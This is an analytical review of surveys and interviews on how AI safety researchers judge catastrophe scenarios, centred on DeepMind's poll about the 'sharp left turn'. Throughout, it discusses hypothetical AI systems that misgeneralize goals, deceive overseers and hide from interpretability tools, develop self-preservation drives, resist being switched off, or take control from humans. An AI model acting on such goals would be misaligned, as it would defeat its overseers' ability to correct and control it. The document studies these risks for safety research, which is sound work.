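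Several respondents doubted that the dangerous problems would stay hidden until too late. On argument 13, one expected to see the problems demonstrated in advance. Another pointed out that researchers can look for examples in weaker systems even if the problems wouldn't arise there naturally, and said people had already produced goal misgeneralization. (Soares would probably answer that producing misgeneralization in a small system doesn't test whether a solution still works after a jump in capabilities.) A third mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, expecting some problems to appear early and others only later.

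One respondent asked why developers would need alignment to generalize from safe to dangerous situations when they could train a system to do what they want in the dangerous ones. That would help if capabilities rose slowly enough to allow more training along the way, but not if the system could already resist further training when it first encountered the dangerous situation.

### What the ratings leave out

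Krakovna recognized that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it increased the risk, and that many of them then chose a rating near the middle. She thought the poll would have been better with two scores, one for agreement with the statement and one for agreement with its implications.

The format also makes it impossible to count the respondents who believe in abrupt misgeneralization, because they would have to accept several claims together. The tables sort the ratings for each argument from "agree" to "disagree". This protects respondents' anonymity, but it means readers can't tell whether the same people accepted different arguments.

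A majority could accept each part of the story even if nobody believed all of it. In a hypothetical case where five of the eight people accepted argument 15 and five accepted argument 21, between two and five people would have accepted both. If argument 13 also had five supporters, the number who accepted all three could be anywhere from zero to five.

The team identified the questions behind its sharpest disagreements, including whether capabilities would increase smoothly and whether people would know how capable their models were. These questions are separate, because a smooth increase can still surprise developers who measure it badly, and a sudden one is less dangerous if they notice it before deploying the system. The team listed better ways to monitor and control capabilities among the implications for its own work.

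In a later comment, Krakovna said she expected that the overall pattern of agreement "probably still holds" for the team, by then part of Google DeepMind, or might have shifted somewhat toward disagreement with Yudkowsky. But she had not repeated the poll and said she didn't really know. She also said the team was working on basically everything it had listed as an implication in 2022.

Her own views had changed in ways that might explain a shift. She thought the best language models of the time were surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability, meaning they did not choose actions mainly as means to some further goal. She also thought their skill at deception had so far lagged behind their usefulness for alignment research, though this could change. These observations are mildly reassuring about the systems she had seen, but someone who believes in the sharp left turn could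 accept both, because they are not evidence about whether capabilities might later jump.

### How DeepMind's threat models treat suddenness

In November 2022, eight members of DeepMind's safety team, including Zachary Kenton and Shah, published their review of threat models in *Clarifying AI X-risk* and a longer companion post. They sorted other people's scenarios and described a threat model that they could agree on themselves.

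Goal misgeneralization is central to this shared model, which leads to a misaligned system that seeks power. Suddenness is not part of it. Krakovna later compared the model with the sharp left turn, claim by claim:

| Claim in the sharp left turn | In the team's shared threat model? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize to many domains | Yes |
| They do so in all these domains at the same time | No |
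| They do so in a discrete jump | No |
| Alignment techniques stop working during the transition | Only in a weaker form |
| Humans fail to step in | Yes |

She concluded that the sharp left turn was a special case of the team's threat model. The team's model requires fewer things to be true, so it must be at least as likely. But the comparison doesn't show how much of that likelihood comes from sudden jumps. A team member could accept the broader model and still think that nine tenths of the danger comes from a sharp left turn.

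An AI system can deceive its overseers only if some of their alignment techniques fail. For example, their interpretability tools might miss its deceptive reasoning. Krakovna expected only a minority of these failures to occur because the techniques were fundamentally unable to cope with the transition to a more powerful system. She thought a technique may also fail because it isn't good enough yet, in which case more work could fix it. Soares thought the transition would defeat the technique even after that work.

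This difference matters for what researchers should do, as Krakovna said in an interview about her posts. If her team decided that the sharp left turn was sufficiently likely, it would want to direct more of its research toward that scenario. She had written the summary of its claims partly because she found the original description a bit vague and her colleagues were interpreting it in different ways in their discussions. A survey that named the scenario without defining it would have had the same problem.

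The team also worked on the scenario. In June 2022, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind published a post on whether capabilities would generalize more than alignment. In November, the team followed its summary of the sharp left turn with a second part on how alignment techniques might apply to it. Shah co-wrote that second part with three others, so researchers evidently do work on scenarios they don't expect to happen.

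Krakovna's assessment of the evidence also weighs against abrupt misgeneralization. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at about 10%, and named misaligned power-seeking as her main threat model. She considered the evidence for specification gaming strong, with more than 70 documented examples. The evidence for goal misgeneralization seemed weaker to her, because experiments had shown it only in systems' behavior. An agent that runs past a coin acts as though its goal is to go right, but that behavior alone doesn't show that it represents such a goal internally.

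She was also unsure how goal-directed AI systems would be. An AI system may seem to pursue a goal when it is only following learned rules of thumb that happen to lead there. This uncertainty would make her less confident in any scenario about an AI system with the wrong goal, including gradual ones. By her own reckoning, her 10% risk estimate is based about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on relevant examples, so weak experimental evidence alone would not lead her to rule out a scenario.

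### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that there will be no large jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as computing power increase gradually.

The plan by Shah, Irpan and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that there will be no large jump, but they gave no probability for one. They could make this assumption while knowing that a large jump is possible. Still, it would be an odd assumption to adopt if they thought a large jump was the most likely route to catastrophe.

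Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has since stated his own view more directly in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin on 4 December 2025. Wiblin asked whether a new model in the next couple of years might be far more capable than expected, or far more "evil" than the one before it.

Shah thought an unexpectedly capable model was "pretty unlikely", because AI development had so far been fairly smooth and continuous. He pointed to a project with the research organization Epoch AI that combined benchmark scores since 2020 into one measure of capability, which showed steady progress. He expected AI to accelerate AI research eventually, but thought it would take years, not months, to get from the first automated researchers to a full intelligence explosion. Even then, he expected progress to remain smooth relative to its inputs.

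Shah gave a different answer about evil models. He said a model's propensity to misbehave could change a good deal from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behavior, could have large effects. If the argument that a model is safe depends on its good behavior, he wants developers to test that behavior before every release.

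So Shah rejects the jump in capability but accepts that alignment can change suddenly. This is a real risk, but it differs from Soares's sharp left turn, in which the system becomes harder to test at the same moment that it becomes dangerous. If a model behaves worse than its predecessor but is about as capable, the kinds of tests that caught problems in the predecessor can still catch problems in the new model.

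Shah also concedes that even if AI progress is smooth, there is some risk that a system's good behavior will fail to generalize when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over. If a system improves by 1% a month, one of those small improvements will at some point give it a realistic chance of taking control from humans, which it never had during training. Like the CoinRun agent after the coin moved, it then faces a new situation with nearly the same skills as before.

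Respondents to the 2022 poll considered a related argument, Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on their "first critical try" with a dangerously capable system. Four of them mostly agreed in their written comments, although two of these called the claim misleading. One of the others added that getting it right might largely mean holding capabilities back until alignment was solved. Someone can therefore reject the idea that capabilities will jump suddenly and still worry that people can't practise on a dangerously capable system before alignment has to work.

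Shah replied that researchers can already practice on the problems behind this risk, such as overseeing superhuman systems and understanding how they work internally. Wiblin pressed him on why success with today's systems should be strong evidence about superhuman ones. Shah's argument is reasonable if capabilities rise smoothly, because each generation then gives some information about the next. It is weakest when systems first become able to take over, because earlier systems will have had no opportunity to show whether they would.

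He also finds no argument strong enough to show that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome, though he thinks it is plausible enough to justify a large effort to prevent it. In his view, current training methods mostly reward performance on short tasks, the longest lasting about a week, so he expects models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than develop the ambitious, long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. This argument would weaken if developers began training models on tasks that last for months or years.

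### How far one laboratory can stand for the field

The poll, the threat-model review, the 2025 plan and the interview broadly agree, but they aren't independent evidence because they reflect the views of a small group of colleagues over several years. Shah and Kenton both helped write the review and the plan, and Shah gave the interview. Krakovna ran the poll, helped write the review and compared its conclusions with the sharp left turn.

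The poll covered eight people. Krakovna estimated that about 20 to 25 people worked full time on DeepMind's two alignment teams at the time. Each respondent accounts for 12.5 percentage points. If eight people drawn at random from a large group split evenly, the share of the whole group who agree could plausibly be from about 16% to 84%. These eight were not drawn at random from the field, and Krakovna warned that they did not speak for DeepMind as a whole or for its broader community of safety researchers.

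Their employer may also have influenced who was available to answer. A researcher who expects tests on one generation of AI systems to reveal little about the next has less reason to join a company whose safety plan depends on such tests. The same effect could favor such researchers at MIRI, where Soares works. The DeepMind researchers' views still help fill a gap, because neither 2021 survey had a known respondent from the company.

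Wiblin introduced Shah as an exception, saying that most people working on AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless there is a massive effort to prevent it. He cited no figures, and his remark doesn't imply that most of them expect a sharp left turn, because goals can also go wrong gradually. It is still a reason not to treat Shah's optimism as typical.

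Connor Leahy of the AI safety company Conjecture takes the opposite view of discontinuities. *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023) summarizes their December 2022 conversation. Leahy expected capabilities to increase rapidly and behavior to diverge far from what developers intended, and he considered this a core difficulty of alignment. He acknowledged that the idea resembled the sharp left turn but said he didn't like the term.

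A poll that asked only whether people believed in "the sharp left turn" might therefore have counted Leahy as a doubter. Asking about the component claims separately, as Krakovna does, avoids this problem if the pollster also records which combination of claims each person accepts.

Krakovna posted a copy of her spreadsheet for other groups to use, and a few people asked her for it, but she later wrote that no other group seemed to have run the survey. Research on AI experts more generally was also at an early stage. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote that no earlier study had systematically explored the patterns of belief behind experts' disagreement about existential risk.

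So most of the direct evidence on how likely researchers consider abrupt misgeneralization comes from DeepMind. Some researchers elsewhere, such as Soares and Leahy, have stated their views at length, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree.

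## Have later surveys and interviews found a leading scenario?

In interviews with 17 AI safety experts, the most common account of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was takeover by misaligned AI. Euan McLean held the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024 and published the results in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) through the research organization FAR AI. He used a standard list of questions that he changed gradually. He chose people for their seniority and for differences in opinion and background, but also for how easily he could reach them.

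McLean asked interviewees whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe and, if so, "what is the most likely way this could happen?" Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked about the cause of a catastrophe in their 2021 survey's conditional question, but they wanted a percentage for each of six options rather than a story. Most interviewees took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, an outcome that people could survive.

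| Answer | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 7 accepted the story to some degree, 2 rejected it |
| Misuse | Several, including 1 who worried mainly about open-source models |
| Extreme inequality that becomes permanent | 1 |
| Collapse of trust in institutions | 1 |
| AI systems run the economy and push humans aside | 1 |
| Strong uncertainty about any single story | 4 |

The rows overlap. For example, Alex Turner rejected the misaligned takeover story and also expected a complicated mixture of job losses, shifts in wealth and gradual loss of human control.

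McLean warns readers not to treat these numbers as votes. He didn't raise every theme in every interview, so "seven accepted the story" means that at least seven people held that view and thought it important enough to mention. Of the other ten, two disagreed and eight have no recorded position, so the number who found the takeover story at least partly convincing could be from 7 to 15.

Takeover may also have come first because of how McLean grouped the answers. The 2021 survey divided misaligned AI among three scenarios, none of which stood out, but McLean put them under one heading. His interviews therefore fit the earlier survey fairly well, and they don't show which version of takeover researchers consider most likely. McLean also listed separately a scenario from Daniel Filan that could count as a gradual misaligned takeover. In it, AI systems build their own factories and chips until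 it no longer makes sense for humans to be in charge, and people end up in something like a wildlife preserve.

### What the interviewees argued

Turner thought that recent AI systems had undermined the assumptions behind the takeover story. People once imagined AI as a "literal genie" that would misread every request, but a language model can usually write the script someone wants from a short description. He still considered a takeover possible, but only if a human asked for one. His point is good evidence against catastrophes that begin with a misunderstood instruction. It is weaker evidence against goal misgeneralization, because a system can understand what its designers want and still pursue something else.

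Nora Belrose gave permanent, extreme inequality a probability of about 5%, compared with about 1% for a misaligned takeover. Most people can now contribute to the economy through their labor, which limits how poor the average person can become. If AI systems are better than humans at everything, that limit may disappear, and politics will determine whether the poorest receive any of the new wealth.

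Gillian Hadfield worried about AI systems that become part of banking, law and other institutions without being able to follow social and legal rules reliably. People would stop trusting the institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy could collapse. She thought recovery would be difficult because trust is hard to rebuild. Neither her scenario nor Belrose's clearly matches any of the five named in the 2021 survey, so both would probably have gone under "other scenarios", the option with the highest median.

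Many interviewees were reluctant to describe any scenario in detail, and McLean often had to push them for a plausible example. Four were especially uncertain. Holly Elmore wasn't very interested in which scenario was most likely. She was concerned about the lack of a convincing reason to think that AI would *not* cause a catastrophe. Someone with this view has no good answer to a question about the leading scenario, and an example they give under pressure may be weak evidence of what they expect.

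In a different part of the interviews, four people thought a "hard takeoff" was likely and one thought it unlikely. McLean uses the term for extremely fast progress after AI systems learn to do AI research, with superintelligence arriving within months, days or even hours. Of the four, David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

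Krueger attributed his fast scenario partly to a jump in capability. He also mentioned political tensions that lead governments or companies to abandon safeguards, and AI systems that quickly gain access to more computing power, data or robots. McLean's standard questions did not cover whether alignment that worked before the transition would still work after it, so the four-to-one count is evidence about speed, not about abrupt misgeneralization as a whole.

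The sample also left out some of the people most likely to believe in it. McLean approached several members of MIRI, where Soares works, but none was available. He regretted this because many interviewees criticized the organization. He referred readers who wanted something more rigorous to a survey of 135 people on "basically this question", apparently the 2021 survey, which invited 135 people and received 75 replies.

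### Two surveys of the alignment community

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports the results of a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on the discussion site LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible respondent.

Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, and did not think current research agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

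Soares could cite the answer about coverage to support his complaint that the field neglects a central problem, although respondents were judging approaches to alignment and could have had many different gaps in mind. In written comments, some called for more research on brain-like AGI and others wanted to collaborate with psychologists and behavioral scientists. The answer about progress is equally hard to connect to a scenario. A pessimistic researcher might expect a sudden jump in capability, or might expect competing companies to ignore good safety methods.

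The respondents were also more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they had expected their colleagues to be. This is compatible with the other result, because research can make significant progress without being on track to solve the whole problem. But it would be too strong to say that researchers think the field is failing.

AE Studio had an interest in how people read the survey because it works on neglected approaches to alignment, and Berg and colleagues presented the findings as a reason to pursue more of them. But they released the anonymized data, so others can check their interpretation.

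Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research. No respondent named MIRI or Google DeepMind as an employer, so the survey may have missed both organizations. MIRI is the organization most associated with the sharp left turn, while Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes there will be no large jump.

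A poll published in 2026 dealt more directly with a particular danger, scheming. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 researchers to respond privately to 14 statements. It then posted 15 statements on the Effective Altruism Forum for the wider community to vote on. Respondents answered on a scale from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement.

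On the forum, 84% of those who voted on one statement agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. CaML collected 1,444 votes across 15 statements, an average of about 96 each, so the 84% probably represents around 80 people.

The panel was much less sure. Its average answer was +0.4, close to neutral, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 2.6. One panelist thought deceiving the tools would be difficult if developers took reasonable precautions, such as avoiding strong training pressure on the system. Another expected an arms race in which each side repeatedly catches up with the other.

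The gap between 84% and +0.4 is hard to interpret by itself because the first is a percentage of voters and the second is an average score. CaML, which had the individual answers, also described the panel as more evenly split. But with 14 people, one panelist switching between −5 and +5 would change the average by 0.7, enough to make it clearly positive or turn it negative.

The statement also presupposes that deceptive AI systems exist. Someone could be certain that such systems would evade interpretability tools and still think nobody will ever build one. The forum result shows that voters doubt interpretability as a defense, but it doesn't show that they consider scheming the most likely route to catastrophe.

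CaML acknowledges that its panelists were probably more interested than other alignment researchers in non-human welfare and in s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Several came from organizations such as Animal Ethics, and none gave MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. The panel's makeup may explain its largest difference from the forum. When CaML asked whether work on s-risks was more important at the margin than work on existential risks, the panel leaned toward agreement (+1.2) and the forum toward disagreement (−1.2).

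The panel disagreed more about this statement than about any other in the poll, with a standard deviation of 3.2 in its answers. The forum voters weren't a random sample of alignment researchers, although CaML advertised the poll on LessWrong and Alexander's blog to reach people outside the forum's usual readership. CaML intended the poll mainly to start discussion, and the results are best read with that in mind.

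### The 2021 question has not been repeated

No later study appears to have repeated the 2021 conditional question. McLean's question comes closest, but he asked 17 people for a likely scenario and did not collect probabilities for competing ones. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked which risks deserve more effort, rather than which are most likely.

It is therefore unknown whether the medians are still as similar as they were in 2021. Language models have become far more capable since then, and respondents might now divide the probability among the scenarios differently. The difference between the 2021 medians and McLean's interviews is not evidence of such a change, because the two studies used different questions, categories and samples.

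### What the wider AI profession knows about these scenarios

Surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger, but most respondents have never worked on safety. For his 2025 survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Two thirds were academics and 9.3% were safety researchers. His percentages for respondents' jobs fit a total of 86 people better than 111, which would mean about eight were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program in Cambridge.

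Field asked how familiar respondents were with several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. This idea connects misaligned goals to takeover, since it explains why a system with an apparently harmless goal might resist being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The summary at the start of Field's paper says that just 21% had heard of it, which exaggerates the unfamiliarity.)

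Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement averaged 3.71 and academics' averaged 3.35. The two groups differed far more on whether people could "always just turn off" an AI system that behaved badly, with averages of 1.29 for safety researchers and 2.93 for academics.

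That difference concerns the third part of Krakovna's version of the sharp left turn, the claim that humans fail to step in. It suggests that some of the disagreement between safety researchers and their colleagues is about whether people could respond to a dangerous system, more than whether the system would want to preserve itself. The evidence is weak because it comes from a small number of safety researchers.

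Respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence were also somewhat more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. The causation could just as well run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Under either explanation, we can't tell which danger they worry about.

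Field also wanted to know which arguments persuaded experts. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings:

- an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- an older essay about technological risks by Bill Joy
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED news article that did not mention existential risk, for comparison

Participants rated Russell's text most favorably, but none of the readings changed opinions much. Only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate difference between the texts.

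In a written answer, one respondent instead thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought that people focused too much on rogue AI and overlooked slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. These concerns resemble those of Belrose and Hadfield. Field published a selection of comments and did not count how many people held each view.

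### Rating many dangers separately

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. It published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, the project asked how concerned people should be about eleven scenarios over the next 30 years. According to TIME (2024), these included rulers who "use AI to control their population" and AI systems that worsen economic inequality.

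AI Impacts reports that at least a third of participants thought each of the eleven scenarios, and an "other" option, deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than half said so about six of the scenarios. Participants rated each scenario separately, so they could express extreme concern about all of them. The question was also about concern in general, which may reflect a scenario's likelihood, its severity or both. For example, a ruler who used AI to control a population for ten years would cause terrible harm, but not an existential catastrophe unless the control became permanent or led to something worse.

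A 2026 study used a stricter format and found that experts' concerns were widely scattered. Researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They asked the experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most common choices:

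| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each chosen three risks at random, 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. About twice that share chose the leading risk, so the experts did have preferences, but nearly three quarters left it out of their top three.

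The order also depends on how the researchers divided the list. Disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality are closely related, and a single category covering both would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts had chosen both. It would have ranked first if it had received more than 26.8%. Grouping may have similarly raised the ranking of misaligned takeover in McLean's interviews.

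This study is also hard to compare with surveys about existential catastrophe because its five-year limit excludes anything a respondent expects in the 2030s or later. Someone who considers misaligned takeover by far the greatest long-term danger could reasonably have chosen cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons as the main risks before 2030.

### Asking about extinction without naming a cause

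The result from AI Impacts that received the most attention came from a different part of its 2023 survey, where one question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, based on 1,321 responses.

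Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also thought the scenarios were unclear about what the imagined AI systems could do and when they would exist, and that such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems.

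Others objected to the survey's framing or its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to participate because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Some questions were based on the premise that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all AI researchers expect. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from AI ethics conferences.

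Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not think this should replace all other research. In her view, the various concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful", so a government deciding how cautious to be about AI could use the overall level of concern without knowing the exact cause.

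Grace's defense is reasonable for that purpose, but van Erven's objection matters to anyone choosing between research projects. Two people may both answer 5%, one because she fears a sudden takeover and the other because he fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. The scenario question can't separate these reasons, because it measured concern about the next 30 years, not each scenario's share of the extinction risk.

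According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, every respondent who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. Of the four versions of these questions, three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. This makes it less likely that the headline result came from one oddly worded question, but respondents can still give similar overall estimates while expecting very different causes.

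AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 for a newer edition of its survey and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their answers about the pace of progress and the nature and impacts of advanced AI. The announcement doesn't mention the eleven scenarios or say whether AI Impacts asked about them again, so the new edition may not settle whether one scenario leads.

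Other surveys have given quite a different impression of how worried AI researchers are. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers "suggests not".

### Concern about automated AI research

The clearest agreement in any of these studies is about the risk of automating AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

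The interviews were about automated research and the explosive growth it might cause, which may explain part of this agreement. People who agree to discuss a topic at length may be more likely to call it important, and the 20 interviewees might have answered differently if the interviewers had simply asked them to name the greatest danger from AI. Academics were also more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

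An October 2026 poll found less agreement on a related question. Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% considered this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Yet most respondents thought the main dangers would come from how people used AI.

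Automated research could lead to several of the scenarios in this debate. It might produce a misaligned system so quickly that nobody has time to correct it, or give one company or government an advantage that its rivals can't overcome. The interviewees most often raised concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, so many of them seem to have been thinking at least partly about AI-enabled human takeover. Those who feared misaligned AI didn't necessarily expect a sharp left turn. Shah, for instance, expects AI to speed up AI research without a sudden jump in capability.

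## Which risks do safety leaders want more effort spent on?

A group of AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more effort spent on preventing AI-enabled human takeover, but on average leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing misaligned AI takeover. The survey took place before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

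*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers what would have caused a catastrophe if one had occurred. The Summit survey instead asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. Respondents answered on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2).

| Risk or field | Mean score |
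|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| "Better futures" work, which tries to make the long-term future go well and not merely avoid disaster | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more or much more effort on AI-enabled human takeover. The mean score was +0.78, which is 46 points in total. With "more" counted as one point, those 43 people contributed at least 43 points. So either nearly all of them chose "more", or votes for less effort offset the "much more" votes.

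The respondents' median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

These figures are not estimates of existential catastrophe from AI, because the question did not mention AI and respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the consequences of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. They thought this might not make the future bad.

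### Why the likeliest danger can get a vote for less

Imagine a respondent who considers both kinds of takeover equally bad and has made these estimates:

| | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at current spending | 20% | 5% |
| Probability after spending another $10 million on it | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

A safety leader might think misaligned AI takeover is four times as likely as human takeover. But because many people already work on misaligned takeover, an extra $10 million might do five times as much good against human takeover. If the total budget is fixed, she should then vote to shift effort from misaligned takeover to human takeover.

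She wouldn't want to move all the money, though. As more people worked on the risk of human takeover, the best projects would be funded and each additional grant would achieve less. She would stop moving money once the next dollar would do equal good in either area.

At least one respondent reasoned partly like this, writing that all the issues deserved much more support and that their answers reflected "which ones seem most neglected". Another wanted the community to put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it in the near term. This respondent had less trust in those agencies to protect against an authoritarian state, because they might help create one.

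In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours still rates power-seeking AI takeover as its top problem, but argues that much more effort should go into keeping AI from concentrating power in very few hands. It knows of only "a few dozen people" working on this. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* also says that far too few people work on the problem, and that Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI do most of the work.

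Newcomers may not achieve much even where there is a shortage of people. 80,000 Hours warns that nobody yet knows what works and that badly executed plans could backfire. For now, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind and leave direct work to those well placed to do it.

### Earlier and later AGI

Respondents scored misaligned takeover differently depending on when they expected AGI, a difference the average score does not show. The survey defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

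Respondents who answered 2032 or earlier leaned toward more effort on misaligned takeover. Those who gave a later year leaned substantially toward less effort, and they account for almost all of the negative average. Because the median answer was 2033, at least 30 of the 59 respondents were in the later group.

The survey did not ask respondents to explain this difference. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 rather than 2030 may be more confident that the existing alignment research effort will make enough progress in time.

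Opinions about the state of alignment could also affect these priorities. In memos written for the Summit, some attendees thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behavior of models trained with reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable. Attendees also disagreed about whether using AI systems to do alignment research was a real strategy or little more than hoping that a superintelligence would turn out well.

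The boundary between the two groups is somewhat blurry. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition of AGI included physical work, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Someone who expects AI to master office work in 2031 and manual work in 2034 falls in the late group, although a system that could do all office work might already be dangerous.

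An early date also does not imply a sudden jump in capability. The survey put sudden and gradual takeover by misaligned AI in one category, so a respondent who wanted more work on sudden takeover and less on gradual takeover might have voted neutral.

### Advocacy ahead of technical research

Fifty-eight respondents also chose which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, picking up to three of 14 options. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%.

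If everyone had picked three options at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. Technical research was chosen somewhat less often than that, even though a single option covered all of technical safety while advocacy and policy work had several. But the limit of three choices may have lowered its share, because a respondent who favored political work could use all three votes on different kinds of it, even if technical research was their fourth choice.

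A low score for technical research doesn't mean these leaders had stopped worrying about misaligned AI, because governments could make misaligned takeover less likely by enforcing safety standards or slowing development. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites the survey in arguing that AI companies already neglect many known safety measures, so extra effort would do more good if spent on persuading policymakers to require them than on more research.

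The essay relies partly on rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world's efforts stay roughly as they are, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller reduction. Someone who accepts even part of that reduction could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still give their next grant to a group that lobbies for a treaty.

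The author runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach and advises readers to discount the argument accordingly. The author points out that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. That ratio may support shifting people from policy research to advocacy, but it doesn't show that there are too many technical researchers. Aligning a superintelligence may require discoveries that no regulator can order a company to make. The author accepts that this may be hard but replies that an agreement would at least give researchers more time.

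Other respondents had different reasons. One wanted to prepare society to react well to a serious but survivable AI accident. Another thought information security, biosecurity and nuclear security were the ways to avoid a takeover. A third wanted "AI slowdown/pause/moratorium" as a separate category and would have given it "much more". None of these choices shows which scenario the respondent found most likely.

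### The guest list and the memos

When the organizers published the results, a commenter named Jan objected that the Summit had mostly attracted people who already agreed with one another. He associated them with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with Constellation and Trajan House, shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He guessed that this group represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

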